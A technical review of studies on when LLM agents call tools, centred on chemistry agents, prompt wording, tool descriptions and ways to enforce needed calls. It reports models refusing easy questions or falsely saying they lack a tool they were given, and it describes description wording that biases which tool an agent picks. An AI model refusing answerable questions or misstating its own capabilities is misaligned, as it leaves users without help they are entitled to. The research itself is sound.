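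Another possibility is that the models learned to refuse from their training data. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, caused this by accident when they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a mix that included public examples of tool use. About 780 of the examples contained phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...". The original model called a tool on all 400 prompts in a standard test of simple function calls. The fine-tuned model answered 374 of them without a call, and in 255 of those answers it wrote that it lacked the tool it had just received. After the team removed the refusals from the training data and retrained the model, it again called the tool on all 400 prompts.

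This shows that a small model can learn a general tendency to refuse from a modest number of examples. It doesn't show that Gemini learned to refuse this way, and the refusals were on questions where the tool did fit.

Some training data is closer to the neutron case. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) introduces a test and a training set on when not to call a tool. In many examples, the model has a related tool that can't answer the question, and the correct response is to say that it can't answer. This is sensible because every question in the set needs outside information, such as tomorrow's weather. But answering directly is never the correct response in the set. A model trained heavily on such data, without enough examples where it should answer directly, could learn to refuse whenever its tools don't fit, even when it knows the answer.

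Common tests wouldn't catch this problem because they don't require the model to answer the question. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard tool-use benchmark, includes questions that none of the available tools can help with. Kovalenko and Redchych point out that it counts any reply without a recognisable call as a correct decline. Phi-4-mini scored 100% on this part because the benchmark's software couldn't recognise any of its calls. Zeng and colleagues used the same benchmark to study over-calling, and they accept either a normal answer or an explanation that the tool is irrelevant. Flash-Lite would do very well on such a test because it skipped the unneeded tool 92% of the time. Its refusals would count as "not needed, not called" in Cheng and colleagues' table, which is a correct decision.

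The learned-habit and scope explanations are compatible, because training may teach a model to treat a tool's scope as a limit. A third possibility, that tools disrupt the model's reasoning, fits less well because recalling the charge of a neutron takes almost no reasoning. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) found that switching to the tool-calling format lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by more than twice as much as running the tool raised it, but the drop was larger for calculations with several steps than for looking up facts.

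### Telling the model that tools are optional

Paturi and colleagues then added an instruction to the system prompt and repeated the whole experiment. The instruction has four sentences, although they call it a one-sentence instruction. The first two describe tools as optional and add that "their availability does not limit your general knowledge". The third tells the model to use a tool only when the question specifically requires it. The fourth tells the model to "answer directly from your own knowledge rather than refusing" if the tool isn't suitable.

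The table shows the percentages before and after the team added the instruction.

| Model | Easy questions correct, with unneeded tool | Tool questions correct | Tool questions with a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4 → 64.4 | 78.8 → 95.8 | 85.8 → 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4 → 93.8 | 98.6 → 94.0 | 99.2 → 97.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 → 93.4 | 95.4 → 86.8 | 98.2 → 98.6 |
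| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6 → 95.2 | 84.6 → 79.8 | 94.4 → 72.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0 → 97.6 | 86.0 → 85.4 | 99.6 → 89.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0 → 83.6 | 35.0 → 87.2 | 100.0 → 99.6 |

The average score on the easy questions rose from 63.5% to 88.0%, closing about 70% of the gap to the score without tools. Llama gained the most, at 45.6 points. Flash-Lite gained 41.0 points but still failed more than a third of the questions.

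Paturi and colleagues take the recovery as evidence that the models had misunderstood what the tool's presence means. But the instruction also orders the model to answer instead of refusing, which could work whatever caused the refusals. A better test would give some models only the explanation that tools don't limit their knowledge, and others only the order to answer. Llama's recovery is also hard to interpret because its score on the tool questions rose even more, so the instruction evidently fixed something beyond a reluctance to answer easy questions.

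Needed tool calls fell most in GPT-OSS 20B and Grok, the two models that had nothing to gain from the instruction. GPT-OSS 20B called the tool on 94.4% of the tool questions before the instruction and 72.4% after it, while Grok's rate fell by about ten percentage points. The most likely reason is the sentence about using a tool only when the question requires it, although a similar "only if necessary" instruction had hardly any effect on most of the models that Sun and colleagues tested. AGAPI, the materials agent, runs on GPT-OSS 20B, so adding this instruction to its prompt would probably recover few answers and might make it skip its database more often.

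The scores on the tool questions are less reliable than the call rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded all the answers using only the question and the model's final reply. That is enough to check the charge of a neutron, but it gave the grader no obvious way to check the current weather in Paris. This might partly explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the tool questions fell by 8.6 points even though it called the tool as often as before.

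### Newer models

The study has other limits. Four of the ten subjects contain repeated questions, and Paturi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. A 76-point drop on 500 questions is too large to be due to chance, but the small changes for GPT-OSS 20B and Grok may be.

A bigger concern is that the models are old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer ones. The closest evidence comes from *OpenVLHarness* (2026), which gave models tools for answering questions about images, such as zooming in, locating objects and searching the web. The paper compares a model's accuracy on questions where it had tools but didn't call any with its accuracy when it had no tools.

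If the tools made a model refuse, its accuracy on these questions should drop, but it hardly did. Accuracy changed by −0.2 points for GPT-6 Sol, −0.5 for GPT-6 Luna and +1.8 for GPT-6 Astra, although Astra's figure comes from only 614 questions. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B, lost 1.8 and 1.6 points, which the paper interprets as a small effect of having the tools in the prompt.

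This is reassuring for the GPT-6 models, but it isn't a replication. The image tools suited the questions, so a model had little reason to think a question was out of scope. The check also included no Gemini models, which showed the clearest suppression in the original study. The only OpenAI model in that study, GPT-OSS 20B, was barely affected.

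## How does wording that never mentions tools change the choice?

People usually don't mention tools when they ask an agent a question, and some phrasings of the same question make the agent much less likely to call one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured this on questions about molecules, in the same study that the heavy-atom example came from.

Their 504 four-option questions include 84 on each of six properties: the number of heavy atoms, the number of rings, the molecular weight, the molecular formula, and the numbers of hydrogen-bond donors and acceptors. The team used RDKit, which can compute all six, to produce the answer key, so a model that calls the right tool and copies the result is always correct.

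### Five ways to ask about the same molecule

Every question came in five wordings. All five contain the molecule, the question and the options, but they differ in the order of these parts and in the phrasing of the request for an answer.

| Wording | Order | How it asks for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question, then molecule | "Answer with the letter of the correct option only." |
| 2 | Molecule, then question | "Reply with a single letter." |
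| 3 | Molecule, then question | "Respond with only the option letter." |
| 4 | Question, then molecule | "The answer is one of A, B, C, D. Give the letter." |
| 5 | Question, then molecule | "Output just the letter of the best candidate." |

When the models had tools, every prompt wording followed the same description of the six tools. The team also wrote each molecule in four notations: the usual SMILES, a SMILES with the atoms in random order, the systematic name, and InChI, another line notation. RDKit worked from a stored copy of the molecule, so neither the wording nor the notation could change what a tool returned.

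The table shows the percentage of correct answers from six open models under several conditions, averaged over wordings and notations. The "empty" tools worked like the real ones but always returned "no information". In the supplied-report condition, the program put RDKit's result in the prompt and the model had no tools to call.

| Model | Reasoning, no tools | Empty tools | Working tools | Supplied report |
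|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52 | 44 | 92 | 99 |
| Phi-4 | 57 | 51 | 75 | 98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 33 | 94 | 99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 54 | 42 | 98 | 98 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 | 45 | 94 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55 | 49 | 100 | 100 |

Every model did much better with working tools but not with tools that returned nothing, so the gain came from the tools' results rather than the extra steps in the loop. However, Phi-4 scored only 75% with tools, compared with 98% when it was given the same information directly.

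When the prompt already supplied the result, no model's accuracy varied by more than six points across the five wordings. If some wordings made the question harder to understand or the result harder to use, accuracy should have varied more. The wording must therefore affect accuracy earlier, by changing whether the model obtains the result.

A model at 99% accuracy might have no room to vary with the wording, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced 27% of the supplied results with wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 23 to 26 points, but they still found no comparison between two models that depended more on the wording than it did without tools. Letting three of the models reason before answering from the supplied report didn't change this.

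### How the call rate determines accuracy

Suppose a model answers $N$ questions and calls a tool on a share $c$ of them. Let $a_1$ be its accuracy on the questions where it called a tool and $a_0$ its accuracy on the others. It gets $N c\,a_1$ of the first group right and $N(1-c)\,a_0$ of the second. Adding these and dividing by $N$ gives

$$\text{accuracy} = c\,a_1 + (1-c)\,a_0 = a_0 + c\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

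Suppose, with invented values, that $a_1$ is 0.98 and $a_0$ is 0.50. A model that calls a tool on 95% of questions scores 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.956. If another wording lowers its call rate to 55%, it scores 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.48 = 0.764. Its score drops by 19 points even though its chemistry knowledge and the quality of its tools haven't changed.

The real figures are similar. When the models called a tool, they got 97% to 100% of the molecule questions right under every wording. Phi-4 called a tool on about half the questions and scored 75% overall, which implies that it got roughly 52% of the others right.

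The equation always holds because it is only arithmetic, but it doesn't measure how much a call helps, since the two accuracies come from different questions. A model might skip the tool mainly on easy questions, such as counting the rings in a small molecule. Its $a_0$ would be high, and $a_1 - a_0$ would understate how much a call would help on a hard question. Skipping the tool mainly on hard questions would produce the opposite error. Estimating the effect of a call requires paired runs like those of Wu and colleagues.

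Modrzejewski and Radzikowski followed individual questions across the five wordings in the four models whose tool-call rate on molecules varied by more than ten points. When a model called a tool under some wordings but not others, its answer also switched between right and wrong on 58% to 63% of those questions. When its decision stayed the same, its answer switched on 0.5% to 28% of questions, depending on the model.

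A model can call tools at nearly the same rate under different wordings and still change its decision on many individual questions. The study also included questions about graphs, which are networks of points and connections. Mistral-Small-24B's call rate on these varied by only six percentage points between wordings, but it changed its decision on 38% of the questions.

### Which words mattered

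The largest effect appeared in Qwen2.5-72B, an older and larger model tested alongside the main six. It called a tool on at most 3% of questions under the third wording, "Respond with only the option letter", and on at least 61% under the other four. When all the wordings ended with the same sentence, it called a tool on every question.

This is surprising because the first wording, "Answer with the letter of the correct option only", means almost the same thing. Perhaps the model took "respond" to cover everything it wrote, including a tool call, and "answer" to cover only the final answer. The experiment can't confirm this, since the two wordings also differ in other ways. Developers often add such instructions just to make answers easy for a program to read, and may not expect them to stop the model from using tools. Nothing prevented the model from writing a call, unlike in the JSON failure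 that Li and colleagues traced to the server.

The request for just a letter also explained most of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B's call rate. On the graph questions, the rate varied by 69 points with the original endings and by 9 with the shared one. On the molecule questions, the variation fell from 22 points to 8. For Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, using the shared ending made little difference, so something else in the wordings affected them.

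No single wording was worst for every model. When the team ranked the wordings by the call rate they produced in each model, agreement between the rankings was never above 0.13 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). A developer therefore can't assume that a wording that works with one model will work with another.

Giving the molecule's systematic name instead of its SMILES also lowered Qwen3-8B's call rate by a third. Accuracy with tools fell by 16 points for Qwen3-8B, 9 for Phi-4 and 8 for Llama-3.1-8B, even though RDKit would have returned the same results. The models may have treated a name more as something to recall than something to compute, but the study didn't test the cause.

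Larger models aren't reliably less sensitive to wording. In the Qwen3 family, the rate of tool calls on molecules varied by 43 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter model and hardly at all in the models with 14 billion or more. But it also barely varied in the 4-billion-parameter model, and it varied by 97 points in the 72-billion-parameter model from the previous generation.

### Changing the description, the loop or the interface

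The team then kept the five wordings and changed other parts of the set-up. The table gives each model's average call rate on molecules, with the difference between its highest and lowest rates across the wordings in parentheses. The last column counts how many of 12 comparisons (three pairs of models in four notations) had a gap between the two models that moved more with the wording than it did when the models answered directly without tools.

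| Change | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B | More sensitive to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 (43) | 50 (27) | 89 (22) | 10 of 12 |
| Four times the token budget | 85 (41) | 53 (25) | Not tested | 4 of 4 |
| Half of the tool results wrong | 84 (42) | 49 (25) | 89 (23) | 0 of 12 |
| Same ending for every wording | 83 (35) | 68 (21) | 95 (8) | 7 of 12 |
| Third tool description | 88 (34) | 64 (30) | 98 (11) | 9 of 12 |
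| First answer without a call refused | 99 (1) | 77 (14) | 91 (21) | 1 of 12 |
| Second tool description | 97 (7) | 94 (6) | 100 (0) | 0 of 12 |

Raising the budget tested whether the models were failing to call tools because they ran out of room. It cut the share of runs in which Phi-4 hit its limit from 22% to 2%, but Phi-4's call rate hardly changed, so lack of room wasn't the main problem.

When the program rejected an answer given without a tool call and asked again, Qwen3-8B almost always called a tool. The other two models often answered without a call again, and the program accepted those answers because it rejected only once.

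When tools returned wrong results, the models called them as often as before, but the comparisons between models became stable. This is because unreliable results lower $a_1$ towards $a_0$ in the equation, so how often a model calls tools matters less. The comparisons were steadier only because the tools had become much less useful, which is a good reason not to treat stability as a goal in itself.

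#### Tool descriptions

The second tool description raised Phi-4's call rate from 50% to 94% and almost eliminated the effect of wording in all three models. The third description helped much less. All three descriptions covered the same tools, but the experiment compared only whole descriptions, so it doesn't show which phrases made the difference.

Moving the description from the user's message to the system prompt raised Qwen3-8B's call rate on molecules to 100% under every wording. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same move widened the gap between the wordings with the highest and lowest call rates from 22 points to 52.

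Descriptions also affect which tool a model calls. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two identical tools, then added a sentence to one description saying that the tool was the most effective function for the purpose and "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly on 78.3% of requests and the original on 10.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 66.9% and 8.5%. Adding only that a tool was "actively maintained" made GPT-4.1 use it about four times as often as the otherwise identical tool.

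Every request in that test needed a tool, so the results don't show whether such a sentence would make a model call tools more often overall. But they suggest that an agent with two overlapping tools, such as two predictors of the same property, may choose the one with the more confidently worded description over the more accurate one.

#### Native interfaces

The three models tested with the native interface always called a tool on the molecule questions, so the wording had no effect on their call rates. These models were more sensitive to the wording with tools than without them in 10 of 12 comparisons using the plain-text loop, but in none using the native interface. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had predicted that the native interface would reduce the effect without removing it.

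The native interface didn't work as well on other questions. On questions about financial tables, Mistral-Small-24B's call rate with that interface ranged from 28% to 90% depending on the wording. On mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's ranged from 24% to 84%. Wang and Sang also measured native call rates on 100 coding problems where the model's format matched the server's. Qwen3-8B called the testing tool on 97 of them, the 4-billion-parameter version on 70 and the 1.7-billion-parameter version on 44.

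A native interface can also miss calls that the model has written, as happened with the Qwen2.5-Coder models. The template that specifies how the model writes a call has to match the parser that recognises it. When Wang and Sang replaced only one of the two, the server still recognised no calls on 200 requests. When they replaced both, it recognised 196.

Plain text can even work better than a model's native tool-calling interface. In *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025), the model first wrote down its thoughts, then listed every available tool with "yes" or "no" next to it. A program ran the tools marked "yes". Across ten models, including GPT-5, this method selected exactly the right tools 87.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the native interfaces. The tasks were customer service and mental health support, and the tools took no arguments.

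Unlike an ordinary plain-text loop, the list requires the model to make an explicit decision about every tool. The improvement may come from that requirement rather than from the plain text. When Johnson and colleagues had a model rewrite the prompts and tool descriptions, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 85.3% with the list but stayed at about 69% with the native interfaces. The native interfaces were less accurate on average but, as in the molecule study, fairly steady.

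### When two models swap places

If wording changes call rates, it can also change which of two models looks better. In the invented example above, one model scored 0.956 under one wording and 0.764 under another. A second model that scored 0.88 under both would be about 8 points behind under the first wording and about 12 points ahead under the second.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski counted a pair of models as swapping places if each led by more than five points under at least one wording. Four of the 15 pairs swapped places on the molecule questions with tools, and none did when the models reasoned without tools. Changing the wording typically moved the gap between two models by 17 points in the plain-text loop and by 2 points with the supplied report.

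On average, picking the model that was best under one wording and using it with the other four lost less than one percentage point on molecules. Under a single wording, pairs of models ranked in the same order as in the five-wording average 85% of the time.

The size of the effect depends heavily on which wordings are tested. The team wrote five more wordings for three of the models. With tools, the gaps between these models varied nearly three times as much across all ten wordings as across the original five, while without tools the variation increased by only 12%. When the analysis accounted for the partly arbitrary choice of wordings, most individual comparisons were no longer statistically clear. The study is therefore good evidence that wording can have an effect this large, but not that it usually does.

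### Changing one verb

The molecule wordings differ in several ways at once, whereas Gong and colleagues changed a single word. They gave Qwen3-8B coding tasks and a tool that writes files. A typical prompt asked the model to "save the function body" in a named file, and the paired prompt replaced "save" with "explore". The model tended to call the tool after verbs such as "write", "add" and "build", and to reply in text after verbs such as "discuss", "review" and "study".

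The team kept 500 pairs in which the verb flipped the decision, so the perfect split in that set partly results from that selection. The model's behaviour with neutral verbs is more informative. It called the tool on 86.7% of tasks with a verb such as "handle" or "process", but on only 32.3% when the prompt contained just the task, so calling the tool was evidently its default once the prompt included an instruction.

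This sensitivity differs in kind from that in the molecule study. "Discuss this function" and "write this function" are different requests, and a model that writes a file only for the second is behaving sensibly. The verb matters because of how well it fits the available tool, and the team's test with two different tools supports this reading. With the file-writing tool available, Qwen3-8B called it on 100% of requests to "write" and 4% of requests to "review". With a tool for submitting reviews, it made a call on 34% of requests to "write" and 100% of requests to "review".

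"Calculate the solubility of this compound" suggests using a property calculator more strongly than "discuss the solubility of this compound" does, though a user might want a reliable number in both cases. If the coding result carries over to chemistry, the model would be more likely to give the second user a number from memory, but nobody seems to have tested this.

#### What the verb changes inside the model

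Gong and colleagues then looked for where in the network the verb takes effect. They copied the hidden states at the last position of a "write" prompt into the matching "discuss" prompt, one layer at a time. Copying them at layer 24 of 36 made the model call the tool in every case.

They averaged the difference between the two kinds of prompt at that point to get a single direction, which they call the tool-call vector. Adding it to prompts with words like "discuss" raised the call rate from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from prompts with words like "write" lowered it from 100% to 0%. The vector also worked on requests to search the web, query a database or send an email, after they adjusted its strength for each.

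The vector had a weaker effect in long customer-service conversations with many tools. Subtracting it prevented 36.7% of calls, and adding it produced a call in 70% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

The prompt's call template already makes a call likely, and the evidence suggests that the verb affects the choice mostly because words such as "discuss" suppress the call, rather than because "write" triggers it. When the team disabled the five internal features that contributed most to this suppression, the call rate on the "discuss" prompts rose from 3% to 25.5%. Disabling five random features from the same layers instead gave a rate of 2.5%. Even with the top five disabled, most prompts still produced no call, so those features are only part of the mechanism. Suppression outweighed promotion in all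 seven models the team examined, which had 4 to 24 billion parameters.

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, found a similar direction without using verbs. They ranked a few thousand questions by how likely the model was to start its reply with a tool call, then used the average internal difference between the top and bottom of the list as the direction. They tested five models with a search engine, a calculator and Python. The models' normal call rates ranged from 7% to 83%. Subtracting the direction lowered all five to zero, and adding it raised four of them to 100% and the fifth to 82%.

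In Qwen3-4B, the added calls raised accuracy on questions about obscure people and things from 29% to 56%, with about one search per question. At high strengths, some models wrote malformed calls or named tools that didn't exist.

Together, the two studies are fairly strong evidence that these models have an adjustable tendency to call tools, separate from which tool they choose. Neither study tested the molecule wordings. Asking for only a letter may act through the same internal state as the verb "discuss", but this is only a guess.

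### Indirect and formal requests

Larger models are also sensitive to wording. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested email and office agents running on GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-K2.6. One language model rewrote each request in several styles, and another checked that each version still asked for the same thing. An indirect request only hints at what the user wants. In chemistry, it might be "I'm not sure what this compound weighs" instead of "Calculate the molecular weight."

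The ToolTalk test counts a conversation as a success only if the agent makes every required tool call and takes no wrong action. GPT-5.6-terra normally succeeded in 52.7% of conversations, but its success rate fell by 22.4 percentage points with indirect requests and by 13.9 points with formal ones. GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell by 19.7 and 16.7 points, respectively. Kimi-K2.6's rate fell by 14.3 points with indirect requests, but its drop with formal ones was small enough to be due to chance.

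GPT-5.6-terra normally succeeded on 90.7% of the office tasks in WorkBench. With formal wording, the share of tasks on which it called no tool rose from 0.4% to 12.2%, and accuracy fell by about the same amount. With indirect wording, it still nearly always called a tool, but more of its calls were wrong, and accuracy fell by 10.7 points, a drop that the call rate alone would not have shown.

When requests were worded indirectly or formally, the agents mostly skipped required tool calls rather than taking incorrect actions. On ToolTalk, the share of required calls they made fell by 7 to 17 percentage points, while the rate of incorrect actions did not clearly change.

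Chen and colleagues suggest that the main verb is part of the reason. On WorkBench, fewer than 5% of the indirect versions kept the original request's main verb as their main verb. Formal versions usually kept the verb but often moved it into a subordinate clause. This fits the results of the verb experiments in smaller models, although the team didn't test moving the verb on its own.

A rule-based program also added grammatical features of four varieties of English to the requests. The Indian English versions lowered GPT-5.6-terra's success on ToolTalk by 14.7 points, and the Colloquial Singapore English versions lowered it by 8.7. The program added as many features as it could, so these drops are worst cases rather than estimates of what real speakers would experience.

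### What the molecule study leaves untested

The email results make it less likely that sensitivity to wording is only a weakness of small open models. But they don't show how a large closed model would respond to different wordings of a chemistry question. The six main models in the molecule study were fairly small, and the tests of other descriptions and the native interface each covered only three. Most of the results also come from a plain-text loop, while many current agents use native interfaces.

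Extended reasoning could greatly change how often a model calls a tool. In the main tests, Qwen3-8B ran with its thinking mode off and called a tool on 84% of molecule questions. With thinking on, it called one on only 12%, because it usually tried to work out the answer itself. The 2,048-token limit on its thinking was often too short for it to finish, so this isn't a fair test of how accurate a reasoning model would be. But the drop in tool calls suggests that call rates measured without reasoning may not apply to models that reason at length.

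The molecule tools were also unusually easy to use, since they needed no input from the model and each answered a question directly. On the graph questions, the team replaced tools that gave the answer with two that gave only pieces of it, such as which points are connected. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 83% to 61%, slightly below the 63% it scored without tools. Differences in call rate no longer explained changes in the gaps between models, since a model could call the tool and still combine the pieces incorrectly. Many chemistry research tasks are more like combining these pieces than like counting atoms.

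RDKit was also always right by design, so a wording that reduced calls could only do harm. The study's music questions involved a less reliable tool. The tool for identifying a piece's key was right only 63% of the time, and having tools lowered the models' accuracy on those questions by 4 to 10 points. A poor yield predictor could likewise make a chemistry agent less accurate. A wording that discouraged calls might then improve the agent's answers, but a developer who looked only at the call rate would mistake the drop in calls for a problem.

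## How should a chemistry agent be instructed and tested?

A developer has to decide which tool calls an agent needs and make sure the agent makes them. Published chemistry agents differ a lot in how firmly their prompts instruct the model to use tools and how much they leave to its judgment.

### What published agents tell their models

ChemCrow's instructions are the strictest. A copy of its prompt, PromptHub's *Chem Crow Agent System Message*, tells the model to solve problems "using the provided tools" and to choose "the most specific tool available for each action". The prompt also lists checks that must come first, and ends the list with "Do not skip these steps." For example, if the user wants to plan or run a synthesis, the model must find out whether the molecule is a controlled chemical and stop if it is.

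The prompt also limits each reply to one tool request or one final answer. This addresses the failure Gurram found, in which a model writes both together. A stop sequence would enforce the rule more reliably.

According to the first version of the *ChemCrow* paper (2023), the check for controlled chemicals is "automatically invoked" when someone requests a synthesis. If only the prompt triggers this check, the model could still skip it. The paper also describes GPT-4 using its own knowledge when PubChem has no safety information on a compound, but GPT-4 must state that it has done so.

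Yu and colleagues don't print ChemToolAgent's system prompt, but their transcripts show that the agent can answer without tools. It did so on a question about optical isomerism, and chose an option it had just ruled out. One of its 29 tools, AiExpert, is the same language model that runs the agent, prompted to answer whatever the other tools can't. When asked whether a compound had certain side effects, the agent put an extra "SMILES:" in front of the structure, got errors from two tools, then asked AiExpert and gave the wrong answer. All three tool calls appear in the log, but no chemistry software contributed to the answer.

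CACTUS, an agent from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), has ten tools for calculating or predicting molecular properties. In *CACTUS* (2024), McNaughton, Ramalaxmi and colleagues describe a prompt that guides the model through the typical steps of answering questions about these properties. In a PNNL article (2025), McNaughton refers to "very specific prompts" that help the agent choose a tool. Every question in the CACTUS test matches one of the ten tools, so the developers clearly expected the agent to use them.

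Some newer agents let the model decide whether to use a tool. *ToxPipe* describes toxicology tools available "at an AI agent's discretion". The prompts for ChemGraph, an agent that runs molecular simulations, warn against unnecessary tool calls and invented outputs (Pham, Tanikanti and Keçeli, 2026, *ChemGraph as an agentic framework for computational chemistry workflows*).

In ChemGraph, Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes skipped the tool call it needed to convert names to SMILES, either writing the structure itself or declining to use the tool. In one example, it assumed that the tool wouldn't accept a systematic name, but it got the right answer after a user told it to make the call. The warning against unnecessary calls may have contributed, but Pham and colleagues didn't test this.

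Magnolia, a computational chemistry agent that keeps a memory of past projects, must go through a checklist before it submits any calculation (Jiang, Navet and colleagues, 2026, *Magnolia*). The rule came from mistakes such as docking a batch of ten-unit peptides with settings meant for five-unit ones. Those calculations finished without errors but gave misleadingly poor scores.

The program doesn't enforce the checklist, so the agent has to start the checks itself. When the team replayed a docking task, runs with Magnolia's memory passed all ten configuration checks, while runs without it passed one to four. Written rules can evidently work well, although the memory contains more than this one rule.

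### Do prompt improvements carry over between models?

The most direct test of this in chemistry is small. van Weesep, Genheden and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Modularity of Agentic Systems for Drug Discovery*, gave seven models 17 tools and 26 questions, such as "What is the molecular weight of caffeine?" They compared three system prompts:

- The default prompt came with smolagents, the open-source framework they used.
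- The "clean" prompt removed the default's irrelevant examples of tool use.
- The "relevant" prompt added chemistry instructions and chemistry examples.

The results showed no clear trend across the three prompts. The default prompt was the best on some questions and the worst on others, including how many atoms a water molecule has. The effect of a prompt also differed between models of the same family, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

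The type of agent had a more consistent effect on average. One type writes Python code that calls the tools, and the other requests tools in a structured format. The code-writing agent scored higher with all five models that could run both types, by 2.5 to 12.9 points out of 100, but the structured-format agent did better on the caffeine question.

The study doesn't show how the prompts affected the decision to call a tool, because GPT-4o graded only the answers. The default prompt is also inconsistent. One of its rules is "Call a tool only when needed", but in one of its examples the agent looks up the pope's age in an encyclopedia and then confirms it with a web search. A model could reasonably learn from that example to make extra calls.

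CACTUS shows larger gains from a chemistry-specific prompt. McNaughton and colleagues compared this prompt with a minimal one that contained little more than the tool descriptions. On 1,000 questions, the small model OLMo-1b got 0% correct with the minimal prompt and 52.2% with the chemistry-specific one. Half of the questions had answers such as yes or no, so guessing should have earned some points. The zero score therefore suggests that the model couldn't produce usable answers with the minimal prompt.

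The gain varied by model and task. Gemma-7b and Mistral-7b did well overall with either prompt, Falcon-7b depended much more on the chemistry prompt, and Llama2-7b scored about the same with both. Ramos and colleagues report that Gemma-7b improved by about 60% at predicting drug-likeness. The CACTUS team needed a specialised prompt for each model.

Worked examples may be more useful than extra rules. Yu and colleagues added five solved questions to ChemToolAgent's prompt, each showing the tool use step by step. On the MMLU-Chemistry exam questions, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 75.7% with GPT-4o and from 70.0% to 82.9% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without tools, five solved examples changed each model's score by less than two points.

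The examples were enough to make Claude do better with tools than without them (82.9% against 78.6%), but GPT-4o still did better without tools. The test had only 70 questions, so the exact gains are uncertain. A developer who changes the model should test the prompt again, even if the new model comes from the same family.

### Five ways to secure a needed call

Besides prompting an agent to use a tool, the developer can build the tool call into the program or check the answer afterwards.

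| Method | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing | The model skips the call or writes one that doesn't run |
| Required call in the program's settings | A call, if the model and server support the setting | Wrong tool, wrong input, or an ignored result |
| Fixed code that runs the tool for a type of question | The chosen tool runs on every question the code recognises | The code misreads the question, or the model ignores the result |
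| Tool result printed in the prompt | The model receives the result | The result is wrong, or the model misreads it |
| Rejecting answers that don't match a logged result | Any accepted value matches one that a tool returned | Wrong input, incomplete data, or a good correction rejected |

An instruction is the easiest to add, but several models in earlier tests made no valid calls even when the prompt required them.

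The required-call setting isn't always available. Amazon's hosting service rejected it with an error message for both Llama models, so van Weesep and colleagues couldn't run their structured tool-calling agent with either. Even when the setting works, the model can call the wrong tool. This mistake would be easy to miss with logP, a measure of lipophilicity that chemists calculate in several ways. The team made such a mix-up visible by instructing the model, in the tool description, to say "Crippen LogP" instead of just "LogP".

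Fixed code takes the decision away from the model. For example, a program could recognise a request for a molecular weight, copy the SMILES from the user's message and run RDKit, so the model can't miscopy the string. Fixed code can also be part of a tool. ChemCrow's synthesis tool asks the user for permission before it starts the robot, so the request doesn't depend on the model.

It makes sense to have fixed code run the tool and print the result in the prompt. This ensures that the tool runs, and the model then only has to read the value, which the models in the molecule study did correctly 98% to 100% of the time. If the output is too long to print, the prompt should name the file that holds the authoritative values, as in the PHREEQC study.

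#### Checking the answer against the log

The last method needs a rule for what counts as a match. Requiring identical numbers would reject answers that the model had rounded correctly. If the answer $a$ has $d$ decimal places, the program could accept it when a successful call returned a value $r$ with

$$|a - r| \le 0.5 \times 10^{-d}$$

In the PHREEQC example, the agent's file gave a pH of 2.75065. An answer with three decimal places can differ from that value by up to 0.0005, so the correctly rounded 2.751 passes with a difference of 0.00035, while the truncated 2.750 fails with a difference of 0.00065. An answer of 3 would also pass, because the allowed difference is 0.5 when there are no decimal places. The program must therefore also require a minimum number of digits.

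The program should also compare the tool's input with the user's question, and it shouldn't count a call to a tool like AiExpert as a calculation. Even with these checks, it can't detect when a database has returned only half of the matching entries.

### Which method suits which question

There is a strong case for using fixed code to calculate exact properties of a structure, such as atom counts and molecular weight, then printing the result and checking the answer. Models can often answer these questions for familiar molecules. All seven models in the drug-discovery study correctly answered that ethene has no rotatable bonds, sometimes without using a tool. But even the best models were sometimes wrong about CC(C)C1CCC1.

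For reaction prediction, the program can run the predictor automatically and print its suggestions, labelled as predictions. It should accept a different answer if the agent shows the prediction and gives a chemical reason, because the predictor may be wrong. *ChemCrow* notes that GPT-4 may do better without tools on well-known syntheses it has memorised, such as those of aspirin and paracetamol. For reaction yields, the best agents on Crucible Bench did no better than guessing the same yield for every reaction, so requiring a yield predictor is hard to justify without evidence that it works on similar reactions.

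Instructions can require the agent to look up a value in a database without requiring it to adopt the result. The answer should state whether the value is measured or calculated. If the agent prefers a remembered value, it should give both that value and the database value, as with the two critical temperatures for magnesium diboride.

Checking an agent's answer against its log isn't enough when sources conflict. In one test, ChemToolAgent had to say whether a compound was a hazardous substance with documented toxicity. Its toxicity predictor gave a probability of 7.85%, with a note that the result might be inaccurate. A PubChem lookup then described the compound as hazardous, and the agent answered yes, but the benchmark's answer was no. Either answer would have matched a result in the log, so the developer also has to decide which source takes priority for each type of question.

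Simulations are harder to automate because the model usually has to choose the settings. The program can still block a job until its input passes the checks, which would guarantee that Magnolia's written rule is followed. It can also reject any energy that didn't come from a completed calculation.

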